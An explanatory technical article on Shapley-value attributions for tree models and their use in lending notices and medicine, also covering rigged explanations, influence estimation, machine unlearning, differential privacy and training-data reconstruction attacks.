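
A Shapley value divides one prediction among the input features by averaging each feature's contribution over all orders of adding them. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to share the winnings of a game among cooperating players. For a feature i,

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where S is the set of features that come before i in an order, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known.

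Suppose a lender's model is a single tree, grown on 100 past applicants, and the lender declines anyone with a positive score.

| Leaf | Past applicants | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio under 0.35 | 60 | −1 |
| Debt ratio 0.35 or more, no missed payment | 30 | 0 |
| Debt ratio 0.35 or more, missed payment | 10 | +2 |

A new applicant has a debt ratio of 0.45 and a missed payment, and so scores +2. If nothing is known, the expected score is the average over all 100 past applicants, −0.4. If only the debt ratio is known, the applicant belongs with the 40 in the lower two rows, whose average score is +0.5. If only the missed payment is known, the score has a 60 per cent chance of being −1 and a 40 per cent chance of being +2, so the expected score is +0.2.

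| Order | Credit to debt ratio | Credit to missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio, then missed payment | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Missed payment, then debt ratio | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.35 | 1.05 |

The two Shapley values add up to 2.4, the gap between this applicant's score and the average.

The Saabas method, an older shortcut for trees, uses only the order in which the tree tests the columns. That order is the top row of the table, so the method would rank the missed payment as the main reason, while the Shapley values rank the debt ratio first. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) showed that this shortcut systematically gives too little credit to tests near the top of a tree. A developer can make a model depend more on a column and see that column's credit fall.

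Shapley values avoid this fault. For a given v, they are the only additive attributions with three properties: they add up to the prediction, a column with no effect on v gets zero, and a column's credit never falls when its contribution rises. But the proof does not determine which v to use.

### How TreeSHAP avoids the sum over subsets

With M columns there are 2^M possible sets S. Lundberg and colleagues explained a kidney-disease model with 333 columns, which has more than 10^100 possible sets. Computing exact Shapley values for an arbitrary model is NP-hard, so general methods estimate them from a sample of sets.

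TreeSHAP relies on each path in a tree testing only a few columns. For any set S, the weight of a leaf is a product with one factor for each column on its path. For a column in S, the factor is 1 if the applicant's value leads towards the leaf and 0 if it leads away. For a column outside S, the factor is the share of training rows that went towards the leaf. In the small tree, the +2 leaf has a weight of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 when nothing is known, and 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 when only the debt ratio is known. Columns not on the path have no factor, so they don't affect the weight.

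On a path with five columns, this leaves 32 sets to consider instead of 2^333. TreeSHAP avoids listing even those 32, because the Shapley formula gives equal weight to sets of the same size. It keeps one running total for each size and updates the totals as it moves down the path. At the leaf, it removes one column at a time from the totals to find that column's share. It then adds up each column's shares across the trees.

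For T trees with at most L leaves and D levels each, the running time is proportional to TLD², compared with TLM2^M for the direct calculation, where M is the number of columns. The kidney model had 2,300 trees of up to five levels, so explaining one patient takes about 1.8 million basic steps (2,300 × 32 × 25). Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain the whole dataset with similar precision, and more than three years for the interactions between pairs of columns.

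### Results on three medical datasets

Lundberg and colleagues trained boosted models on three medical datasets and combined thousands of individual explanations to see what each model had learned. One model predicted deaths over 20 years among 14,407 Americans. Some laboratory results had little effect on its predictions on average but a large effect for a few people, and these rare effects always raised the predicted risk. A blood pressure of 180 added more to the predicted risk of younger people than of older ones. The difference in risk between men and women was largest at about age 60.

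In the model of the kidney data, which covered 3,939 patients, a high white blood cell count raised predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen was also high. This pattern fits a medical theory about inflammation but does not test it.

The third model, which predicted how long 147,000 hospital procedures would take, shows how explanations can help with monitoring. The researchers trained it on one year of data, ran it on the next three, and deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through. They measured how much each input column contributed to the model's error, rather than to its prediction. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the share of the error due to the room 6 column changed sharply.

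The same plots also revealed two problems that nobody had introduced deliberately. A temporary fault in the records system had corrupted some entries about general anaesthesia, and a column on atrial fibrillation became misleading as staffing and technology changed. This kind of monitoring requires the true outcomes. A hospital learns the length of an operation the same day, but a lender may wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults.

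### Two copies of one column

Suppose a model uses only column A, the number of missed payments reported by one credit bureau. Column B holds the same number from another bureau, but no tree tests it. For one applicant, the model outputs 1, while its average output is 0.5. Two reasonable definitions of v divide the credit for this 0.5 difference differently between the columns.

The interventional definition fills in unknown columns from other people's rows, regardless of how those columns relate to the known ones. Setting B to the applicant's value then doesn't change the expected output, so A gets 0.5 and B gets 0. The conditional definition uses the expected output for people who share the known values. Knowing B reveals A, so whichever column comes first in the order gets the full 0.5. Each column therefore gets 0.25 when averaged over the two orders.

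This can change what a lender tells the applicant. Suppose the model also uses two unrelated columns, with a short credit history adding 0.4 to the score and high utilisation adding 0.3.

| Column | Interventional credit | Conditional credit |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, bureau A | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Missed payments, bureau B (unused) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Short credit history | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| High utilisation | 0.3 | 0.3 |

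A lender that stated the top two reasons would mention missed payments under the interventional definition but not under the conditional one. A lender that stated the top four reasons under the conditional definition would include a column the model never used.

The interventional definition has a weakness too. If the trees did use both columns, applying it would mean running the model on applicants with missed payments at one bureau and none at the other. The data contain no such applicants, so the model's output for them is arbitrary. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) concluded in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice of definition depends on the purpose. A notice about a lender's decision should describe the model, while a researcher looking for risk factors may care more about which columns contain the information.

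TreeSHAP's default version approximates the conditional definition, using the row counts stored in the trees. But it gives B no credit, because no path tests B. Another version applies the interventional definition, and its running time is proportional to TRL, where R is the number of reference rows. According to FinRegLab, lenders often choose this slower version for XGBoost because research suggests it is more accurate.

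### What US lenders must tell applicants

Two federal laws require US lenders to explain certain credit decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that takes adverse action must give the applicant its principal reasons. Adverse action includes refusing credit on the terms requested, closing an account and declining to raise a credit limit. If the decision relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties, such as disclosing the key factors that lowered the applicant's credit score.

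The reasons must be specific and accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. "You did not meet our internal standards" is not enough. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one the applicant can't change, such as a past bankruptcy. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Regulators discourage lists of more than four or five reasons, because long lists are hard to absorb.

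The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the detailed rules, told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific reasons. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents. The law firm Steptoe notes that many of the withdrawn documents interpreted the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or Regulation B, the rule that implements the Act.

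Withdrawing guidance does not repeal the statute or the regulation, and FinRegLab described the same duties as current in April 2026. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) repeats that reasons must be specific and reflect the factors actually scored. It addresses lenders that pick reasons from the agency's sample list even when none of them fits. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, marks the 2022 circular as withdrawn in its online library but has no such note on its entry for the 2023 circular. This suggests the 2023 circular still stands, though a lender should confirm with the agency.

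### From attributions to stated reasons

Some lenders used to explain a complex model by fitting a simple linear model to its outputs and explaining the linear model instead. FinRegLab says such substitutes are not accurate enough for adverse action notices. Most lenders with complex models now start from Shapley values or a related method. For neural networks, they tend to use Integrated Gradients, so the duty to give reasons does not by itself require lenders to use trees.

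A model may have dozens of columns about the same thing, so a raw ranking can fill the notice with near-duplicates. In FinRegLab's example, the four columns with the largest Shapley values all count late payments on cards, over different periods and types of card. The lender can group related columns and add up their Shapley values.

| Reason on the notice | Columns in the group | Total Shapley value |
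|---|---|---|
| Recent late payments on cards | 4 | 0.7 |
| Credit utilisation too high | 2 | 0.2 |
| Unsecured balances too high | 1 | 0.1 |
| Recent bankruptcy | 1 | 0.1 |

The applicant now learns about three problems that the ungrouped list would have left out. Grouping also makes the choice between definitions less important. If a lender puts both bureaus' missed-payment columns in one group, the group gets 0.5 under either definition. But overly broad groups hide what the model did, and a lender could use them to conceal an awkward factor under a heading such as "credit history".

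The wording of a reason needs care when risk does not consistently rise or fall with a feature, as with credit utilisation. "Utilisation too high" would be false for an applicant who lost points for hardly using their cards. Some lenders prevent this with monotonic constraints, while others write separate reasons for high and low values.

The lender also has to choose a reference group, because a Shapley value explains the gap between one applicant and a set of other people. Suppose six of the 60 past applicants with low debt in the small tree had also missed a payment. The interventional values for the declined applicant are then as follows.

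| Reference group | Debt ratio | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 applicants | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| The 90 approved applicants | 1.40 | 1.27 |
| The 30 who only just qualified | 0 | 2.00 |

Everyone who only just qualified also had a high debt ratio, so the applicant differs from them only in the missed payment. Compared with all applicants, the debt ratio matters slightly more than the missed payment. Both answers are correct because they use different comparison groups. Regulatory guidance allows lenders to compare an applicant with those at or just above the passing score, or with the average of all applicants, and accepts other methods that give similar results. FinRegLab reports that many lenders use approved applicants as the comparison group. Two lenders with identical models could therefore lawfully give the same person different main reasons for a decision.

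To test the reasons, a lender can replace all the values behind one reason with those of a randomly chosen strong applicant and score the application again. The predicted risk should fall, and the reason should drop down the list. Repeating this for reasons left off the notice shows whether changing any of them would have lowered the risk more. In the small tree, removing the missed payment lowers the score from +2 to 0, and lowering the debt ratio instead brings it to −1. Either change would lead to approval. FinRegLab cautions that the test is imperfect because related columns not included under the reason stay unchanged.

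### Patterns that are not causes

An attribution describes how a model uses a column, but does not show that changing the column would change the outcome. The best-known example comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A rule-learning program trained on the project's data found that patients with asthma were less likely to die. They did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Sending them home based on the prediction would have put them in danger.

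Neural networks were the most accurate models in that project, but the researchers chose logistic regression because they could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using data on 14,199 pneumonia patients. They used a restricted form of boosting whose descendant is now called an explainable boosting machine. Its score is

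F = β + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ),

where β is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one column, and each fⱼₖ is a surface for one pair of columns. Training cycles through the columns and, at each step, adds a small tree that uses only the current column. Adding up all the trees for a column gives its curve. The program then adds a limited number of pairs that reduce the remaining error.

A doctor can read every curve, and the curves are the model itself, not a summary of it. The asthma term visibly lowered the predicted risk, and an expert could delete the term or set it to a sensible value. Deleting the asthma column before training would have been less reliable, because other columns, such as a history of lung disease, could have picked up part of the pattern.

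This readability did not reduce accuracy on the pneumonia data, where the model with pairs had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for ordinary boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. On a much larger task, predicting hospital readmission, it was as accurate as boosted trees. It may be less accurate than boosted trees for a lender whose data contain strong interactions among three or more columns, because this kind of model cannot represent them.

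Shapley values could have revealed the asthma problem in an ordinary boosted model too, since a plot of the asthma column's attributions would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Correcting the problem would have been harder, because splits on asthma might be scattered over hundreds of trees. Neither tool could have explained the pattern, because that required knowing how hospitals treat asthma.

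Simpler models are not always easier to interpret. Lundberg and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, and the effect of body mass index was curved. A linear model could not follow the curve, so it put weight on irrelevant columns that happened to be related to it. Boosted trees used only the two correct columns. An explainable boosting machine can also follow such curves, so it avoids this failure.

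The additive form also makes the attributions less arbitrary. If the model has no pairwise terms, a column's interventional Shapley value is the height of its curve for this applicant minus the average height over the reference group, whatever the order of the columns. The values still depend on the choice of reference group and on how training divides an effect between two similar columns, which it can do in many ways.

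### Explanations that a developer can rig

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a dishonest developer can hide what a model does. LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP test a model on artificial rows, which often look unlike real ones. The researchers trained a detector to recognise the artificial rows. Their model used race or gender to decide real cases, but switched to a harmless rule when the detector flagged a row as artificial. The explanations often attributed the model's decisions to the harmless columns, and LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

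The two-bureau example shows how this could affect trees if we add an unrelated column C, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The model returns A when A and B agree, and C when they differ. Among real applicants A and B always agree, so every decision depends on A alone. For an applicant with a 1 in all three columns, the interventional values are 0.21 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.08 for C. A now gets less than half the credit it had before, and C gets some, although no real decision has changed.

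A bank's validators have some defence if they can inspect the trees. The model normally stores how much training data reached each branch, so a branch that affects the explanations but receives almost no real rows should look suspicious. This check fails if the developer hides the switch in code outside the trees, or if the bank bought the model from a vendor that keeps the model secret.

Rigging the reference group is easier because it doesn't require changing the model. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes how to pick reference rows that make a sensitive column look unimportant while the sample still passes statistical checks. In the small tree, comparing the applicant with people who only just qualified was enough to cut the debt ratio's credit to zero. A bank can reduce the risk by having someone other than the developer choose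 the reference group before anyone sees the results.

### Reasons that guarantee the decision

A formal explanation, or sufficient reason, is a set of column values that guarantees the decision whatever the other columns contain. Removing any value from the set would break that guarantee. For the declined applicant in the small tree, the set contains both the high debt ratio and the missed payment, because changing either could lead to approval.

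Sufficient reasons can contradict Shapley values. In the two-tree model from the section on robustness, crossing the debt-ratio threshold raises the score by 1.5 and crossing the utilisation threshold raises it by 1.1. If half of all applicants have a high debt ratio and one in ten has high utilisation, the Shapley values for an applicant above both thresholds are 0.99 for utilisation and 0.75 for the debt ratio, so utilisation looks like the main reason. Yet the model declines everyone with a high debt ratio and approves everyone else, so lowering utilisation would not have got this applicant the loan.

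Part of the conflict comes from explaining the score instead of the decision. If the output is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, utilisation gets no credit in this example. Explaining the decision does not solve the problem in general, however. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives examples of small classifiers in which a column irrelevant to the decision gets more credit than one that matters. The examples prove that this can happen, but they don't show how often it does in real credit models.

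The search for a sufficient reason uses the same kind of solver as robustness verification. The program starts with all of the applicant's values fixed, then frees one column and checks whether the decision could change. If it could, the program fixes the column again. It repeats this for every column, so a model with 300 columns requires 300 queries. Because freed columns can take any value, each query tends to be harder than checking a small change. *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) gives a faster way to do this search for boosted trees.

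The guarantee covers impossible applicants as well as real ones, so a sufficient reason may include many columns that matter only for the impossible ones. One decision can have several sufficient reasons, depending on the order in which the program frees the columns, and the method does not rank the columns within each. US law requires the principal factors the lender scored, which is closer to a ranking. Lenders may therefore do better to use sufficient reasons to check a notice than to write it. If a stated reason appears in no sufficient reason for the refusal, the applicant could not have changed the decision by changing it.

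### Whether explanations improve decisions

Lundberg and colleagues, who developed TreeSHAP, found that it did best overall on 21 measures of explanation quality, and that Shapley values matched people's intuitions in 12 simple scenarios. They chose those tests themselves, and none of the tests measured whether the explanations helped doctors or lenders make better decisions.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (2018), came closer. It used boosted trees to predict dangerous drops in blood oxygen and showed anaesthesiologists the risk and the factors behind it. The doctors predicted these events better with the system than without it. The researchers estimated that doctors who now anticipate 15 per cent of them could anticipate 30 per cent with its help. But the doctors saw the predictions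 and explanations together, so the explanations may have contributed little to the improvement.

Jabbour and colleagues tested model predictions with and without explanations in a randomised study of 457 clinicians (*JAMA*, 2023). The participants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced each prediction. The researchers deliberately biased some of the models.

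| Help given to clinicians | Change in accuracy (percentage points, from 73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model, with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from a bad model, even though the heat maps should have made some of its biases visible. These explanations were for image models, and a ranked list of laboratory results might work better or worse.

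Evidence about loan officers is thinner. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked members of the public to predict apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, probably because they had too much to look at. Loan officers have more experience and more at stake, so a bank would need to test its own staff, including on cases where the model is wrong.

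## Tracing, deleting and protecting training data

Shapley values attribute a prediction to the values in one person's record. A lender or hospital may also want to know which past cases shaped the prediction. It may need to remove someone's record from a model, prevent the model from leaking records, or find records that someone has tampered with. The usual methods for neural networks rely on parameter gradients or hidden representations. Boosted trees have substitutes for most of these methods, but several of the substitutes are more complicated because removing a single record can change the trees' structure.

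### Which past cases shaped a prediction

The most direct way to measure a training row's influence is to retrain the model without it and compare the predictions. This works for any model, but it is slow. If one training run takes two seconds, testing each of 100,000 loans takes about 56 hours.

Influence functions, a statistical technique that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect without retraining. The influence of training row i on the loss for another row e is

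I(i, e) = −∇ℓ(e)ᵀ Q⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of a row's loss with respect to the network's parameters, and Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The right-hand part, −Q⁻¹∇ℓ(i), estimates how the parameters would shift if row i counted slightly more. Multiplying by ∇ℓ(e) turns that shift into a change in the loss for row e. A negative result means that row i helps the prediction.

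The formula has no term for a tree's splits, and the six-loan example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the lender wants to know how applicant D, who defaulted, affects the first tree's output for applicant E. The split at a debt ratio of 0.35 puts D, E and F in the same leaf, whose value is +0.286.

| Way of estimating E's leaf value without D | Result |
|---|---|
| Use the derivative of the leaf value with respect to D's weight | +0.041 |
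| Keep the split and recalculate the leaf value | 0 |
| Retrain the tree | −1.000 |

The derivative is −(g + hw)/(H + λ). With D's values of g and h, it equals 0.429/1.75 = 0.245, and subtracting this from 0.286 gives the first result. Retraining gives a very different answer because the best split on debt ratio moves to 0.52. (A split on income that separates the same people does equally well.) E then shares a leaf with three other applicants who repaid, and changes from fairly high risk to low risk. Every later tree would also start from different gradients. With only six rows, each carries so much weight that the example exaggerates the effect.

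Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, adapted influence estimation to boosted trees by holding the splits fixed. Their LeafRefit method removes a row and recalculates the leaf values, tree by tree. LeafInfluence instead uses derivatives and tracks how changes in earlier trees affect later ones. The derivatives are exact for a tiny change in a row's weight, which doesn't alter the splits, but deleting a row is a much larger change.

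Sharchilev and colleagues used census data to compare LeafRefit's ranking of influential rows with the ranking from retraining, on a score where 1 is perfect. LeafRefit scored 1.00 for rows whose removal left the trees' structure unchanged and 0.10 for the others. LeafInfluence scored 1.00 in both groups, but only at predicting the effect of a tiny change in a row's weight.

The methods can still help find gaps in the data. In a test on hospital readmissions, the researchers cut the number of readmitted patients in their forties in the training data from 169 to 17. The overall readmission rate fell only from 10.7 to 10.0 per cent, so someone checking just that rate could have missed the problem. Both methods identified the few remaining readmitted patients in their forties as the training rows that mattered most to predictions for that age group. A hospital that saw this result would know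 which records to collect more of.

### A faster method, and a surprise about retraining

In *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) compared eight methods on 22 datasets and four tree packages. In their main test, they removed the training rows each method ranked most influential, retrained the model, and measured how much worse its predictions became.

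Their own method, BoostIn, did best or tied for best in most of the tests. It goes through the trees in order and counts a training row's influence only where that row shares a leaf with the row whose prediction is under study. At each shared leaf, it estimates how the training row changed the leaf value and how that changed the loss, then adds up the results. BoostIn was about 10,000 times faster than LeafInfluence, which was slower than retraining the model once for every row.

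Another method, TREX, adapts a neural-network technique that measures how similar two rows are in the network's hidden representation. TREX instead compares the leaves the rows reach in the trees. It did well at predicting the effect of changing the labels of influential rows, a test on which BoostIn was weaker.

Leave-one-out retraining, often treated as the gold standard, did poorly at finding groups of influential rows. It correctly identifies the single most influential row, but removing its top two rows had less effect on average than removing only the first. Brophy and colleagues traced this to changes in the splits. Removing one row can trigger a new split that greatly changes a prediction, and removing a second can undo it. Methods that hold the splits fixed leave out these changes and pick rows that resemble the case being explained, so they are better for finding a group of relevant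 past cases. A lender that needs to know what effect one particular record had must retrain without it.

Influence estimates can also help find wrong labels. The researchers flipped the labels of 40 per cent of the training rows and checked how many each method found. BoostIn was among the best, but inspecting the rows with the highest loss worked about as well. A bank cleaning its loan data could start by inspecting its highest-loss rows, since this needs no special software.

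### Deleting a person's data from a forest

Privacy laws in the European Union and California give people a right to have their data deleted. *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) notes that complying may require an organisation to update any model trained on the data. Removing a row's influence from a trained model is called machine unlearning. Exact unlearning gives the same model as retraining without the row or, if training involves chance, the same probability of each possible model. Approximate unlearning is faster but does not guarantee this match, as *Machine Unlearning for the XGBoost Model with Network Intrusion Datasets* (2026) explains.

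Some approximate unlearning methods for neural networks adjust the weights using first or second derivatives of the loss, according to *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024). Tree models need a different approach, because the program has to determine which splits would have been different without the deleted data.

Brophy and Lowd designed a random forest called DaRE that can delete training data quickly. It stores the number of rows and positive cases on each side of every candidate split. To delete a row, the program subtracts it from those counts and checks whether the current split is still the best. If it is, the program moves down to the next node; otherwise, it retrains only the part of the tree from that node down.

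Two further changes make retraining rarer and faster. DaRE considers only a small random sample of thresholds for each column, usually between 5 and 25. It can also choose the splits in the top layers at random. Those splits take the most computation to redo because they affect the most rows, and choosing them at random means they hardly depend on any one person's data.

DaRE deletes training rows exactly. Across 14 datasets, deletion without random top layers was typically 257 times faster than full retraining. Adding those layers made it up to 1,272 times faster and lowered predictive performance by no more than about one percentage point. On a dataset of 11 million rows, retraining took 1.3 hours and one deletion took an average of 0.28 seconds. When the researchers chose rows that took more computation to remove, the typical speedup fell to between 52 and 263 times.

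DaRE needs much more memory than an ordinary forest. For a table of 285,000 card transactions, the data and the DaRE forest together took 594 megabytes, compared with 34 for an ordinary forest. DaRE also relies on the trees in a random forest being independent, and Brophy and Lowd left boosted trees to future work.

### Deleting data from boosted trees

In a boosted model, a change to one tree alters the gradients used to build all the later ones. DeltaBoost (Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces this dependence by training different trees on different rows and rounding the gradients, so that deleting a row affects fewer trees. Khalil, Yu and Liu independently replicated its results in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2023 Paper*.

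*Machine Unlearning in Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (Lin, Chung and colleagues, 2023) keeps the ordinary form of boosting and uses extra information saved during training to delete rows. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025), by the same researchers, extends the method to add rows as well as delete them, without changing the number of trees.

The 2025 method stores the sums of g and h, the first and second derivatives of the loss, for every candidate split. To delete a loan, it subtracts that loan's values from the sums and recalculates the gains. By default, it keeps the current split if that split still ranks in the top 10 per cent of candidates, and otherwise regrows that part of the tree. It then updates the leaf values. To save time, it keeps using some outdated gradients in later trees until it has to regrow part of a tree. Reusing splits and gradients in this way makes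 the deletion approximate.

The table gives times in seconds for models of 100 trees, using one processor thread.

| Dataset (training rows) | Delete one row | Delete 1% of rows | Retrain with LightGBM | Retrain with XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (105,000) | 0.055 | 0.355 | 1.8 | 13.3 |
| Particle collisions, SUSY (2.5 million) | 1.3 | 26.0 | 97.6 | 1,635 |
| Particle collisions, HIGGS (5.5 million) | 3.4 | 80.8 | 211 | 2,230 |

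Deleting one row was about 240 to 1,250 times faster than retraining with XGBoost, but LightGBM is the fairer comparison because it retrains much faster. Deleting 1 per cent of the largest dataset was only 2.6 times faster than retraining with LightGBM. The deletion method also used about six times as much memory as LightGBM on that dataset.

In the same tests, DeltaBoost took 89 seconds to delete one row from the credit data. On census data, its error was 18.1 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for ordinary boosting. These figures come from a rival group, and the independent replication covered only the original DeltaBoost experiments.

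A lender with 100,000 loans may do best to retrain the model, since this takes a few seconds and the deletion is exact. EU law generally gives an organisation a month to respond to a deletion request, so the lender could process requests in batches. Checking and approving the new model would probably take far longer than training it. Fast unlearning is more useful when there are many millions of rows or requests arrive constantly. Work on it continues. *FUTURE* (2025), for example, proposes a method for tree ensembles in general.

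### Checking that the data is gone

Because their method is approximate, Lin and colleagues tested whether the deleted rows left traces. They trained models on rows containing a hidden trigger, a pattern that makes a model give a chosen answer whenever it appears. Before deletion, the triggers worked every time. After deletion, the success rate on each of four datasets was only 0.8 to 3.9 percentage points higher than for models never trained on those rows, so a small trace may have remained.

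The researchers also used membership inference, an attack that tries to tell from a model's predictions whether a row was in its training data. With the default settings, the attack was about as accurate as guessing even before deletion, so they used tiny models that overfitted badly. Before deletion, the attack classified all the rows to be deleted as training data. Afterwards, it classified between 13 and 55 per cent of them as training data, compared with 39 to 47 per cent of rows the model had never used. In the smallest test, the researchers deleted only about six rows, and a failed attack does not prove that a better one would also fail.

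The most direct check compares the updated model with one retrained from scratch. After one deletion, the two models' predictions matched on 99.8 per cent of test rows in the credit data but only 96.2 per cent in the forest-type data. It is unclear how much of that 3.8 per cent disagreement comes from the shortcuts and how much from retraining, which can change a split when one row is removed.

Brophy and Lowd warn that even when deletion is exact, someone with access to the model before and after an update may be able to work out which row was removed. A bank that deletes one customer at a time and sends each new version to its partners would be more exposed to this than one that deletes in batches.

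### Adding noise to protect individuals

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about whether any one person was in its data. If two tables differ by one row, the probability that training produces a model from any given set can differ between them by a factor of at most e^ε. Many methods also allow a tiny probability δ of exceeding this limit. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε = 0.1, 2.7 when ε = 1, and 22,000 when ε = 10, so protection at ε = 10 is very weak.

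Developers usually train private neural networks with differentially private gradient descent, which limits the size of each row's parameter gradient and adds random noise to the sum before each weight update. A boosted tree has no such gradient for its splits, so its training program has to add noise wherever it uses the data. Adding noise only to the leaf values would leave the choice of splits unprotected.

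*DP-XGBoost* (2021) identifies three such places: the choice of split, the leaf values, and the list of candidate thresholds, which the package derives from the values in each column. *MammothDP* (2026) also adds noise to the starting score and to the count of training rows.

A program can choose a split privately by picking one at random, with each split's probability proportional to exp(ε × gain/(2Δ)), where Δ is the most that one row can change a gain. In the six-loan example, the gains were 0.514 at a debt ratio of 0.35 and 0.400 at 0.52. If Δ and ε are both 1, the better split is only 6 per cent more likely to be chosen than the other. With 6,000 applicants in the same proportions, the gains would be about 1,331 and 1,064, and the program would choose the better split almost every time.

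*S-BDT* (2023) describes adding noise separately to the sums of g and h used to compute each leaf value. In classification, g lies between −1 and 1 and h between 0 and 0.25, so one applicant can change either sum only slightly. The method can tighten these limits, which reduces the noise but distorts the values of unusual rows. Each row falls in one leaf per tree, so a tree's leaves do not have to split the privacy budget (the total ε that training may use).

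The trees have to share a privacy budget because the privacy cost adds up across the sequence, as *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) explains. In *Privacy-Preserving Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2019) blamed the large accuracy losses of earlier methods on dividing the budget poorly and overestimating how much one row could affect the result. They addressed both problems by limiting gradients and leaf values more tightly and dividing the budget between trees more carefully.

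### What privacy costs in accuracy

The error that privacy noise adds depends heavily on the number of rows. Suppose each of a model's 100 trees gets an equal share of the privacy budget, and half of that share goes to the sums of g. Laplace noise, the standard kind for this definition of privacy, then produces these typical errors in a leaf value of the first tree.

| Applicants in the leaf | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
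|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.0008 |

If two-thirds of the applicants in the leaf defaulted, the true leaf value would be about 0.66. At ε = 1, the noise is larger than that value with 1,000 applicants but hardly matters with 100,000. This calculation leaves out the noise in h and in the splits, but later trees can correct some earlier errors, and methods that use Gaussian noise with tighter accounting need less noise when there are many trees. A small hospital would still have much more trouble with the noise than a national bank.

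Choosing the splits at random, without looking at the data, saves privacy budget. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) points out that only the leaf values then need noise. In 2021, Nori and colleagues applied this idea to explainable boosting machines, the readable additive models from the section on explanations, and reported little loss of accuracy even with strong privacy. Random splits suit these models because each small tree uses only one column.

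Results for random forests are less encouraging. Brophy and Lowd write that private forests often predict poorly, and that researchers tend to compensate by using very small forests or values of ε above 10, which Brophy and Lowd consider meaningless. *How to DP-fy ML* mentions what seems to be an exception, a private tree method that sometimes beat its non-private version, perhaps because the noise kept it from overfitting.

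### Reconstructing the training table

Tree models need privacy protection because they can contain much of their training data. Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, recovered whole training tables from random forests using information that scikit-learn stores in the model. Each leaf records how many training rows of each class reached it, and the path to the leaf gives conditions that those rows must meet. The attack treats these facts as constraints and searches for the table most likely to have produced them.

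By default, each tree in a random forest trains on a random sample of rows drawn with replacement. Ferry and colleagues could reconstruct the data completely when this sampling was turned off, even from a small number of trees, and they still recovered most of the data when it was on. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the attack requires the model file. An applicant who sees only a lender's decision therefore could not carry it out, but a vendor, partner or hacker with the file could. The risk is greater if the owner releases several models trained on the same data.

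Differential privacy reduces training-data leakage but does not eliminate it. In *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests*, Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues (2025) adapted the attack to private forests and still recovered substantial parts of the training data at meaningful privacy levels. The only forests that fully resisted the attack predicted no better than a model that gives everyone the same answer. These findings are consistent with the mathematical guarantee, which limits how much including one person's data can change the result and allows more leakage as ε rises.

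Those results are for random forests, but boosted models also contain information about their training data. XGBoost stores the sum of h for each leaf along with its value. In the six-loan example, the right-hand leaf of the first tree has an h sum of 0.75 and a value of 0.0857. Every applicant starts with h = 0.25, so three applicants reached the leaf. Dividing the value by the learning rate of 0.3 and multiplying by H + λ = 1.75 gives 0.5, so G is −0.5, which means two defaults and one repayment. In later trees h differs between rows, which makes these counts harder to recover.

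*TimberStrike* (2025) exploits the first tree in this way to reconstruct data from XGBoost models in federated learning, where several institutions train a model together without pooling their records. Hospitals often consider federated learning because they can't share patient data, so this is a serious warning. It does not prove that an attacker could recover a whole table from one bank's finished model, as Ferry and colleagues did with forests.

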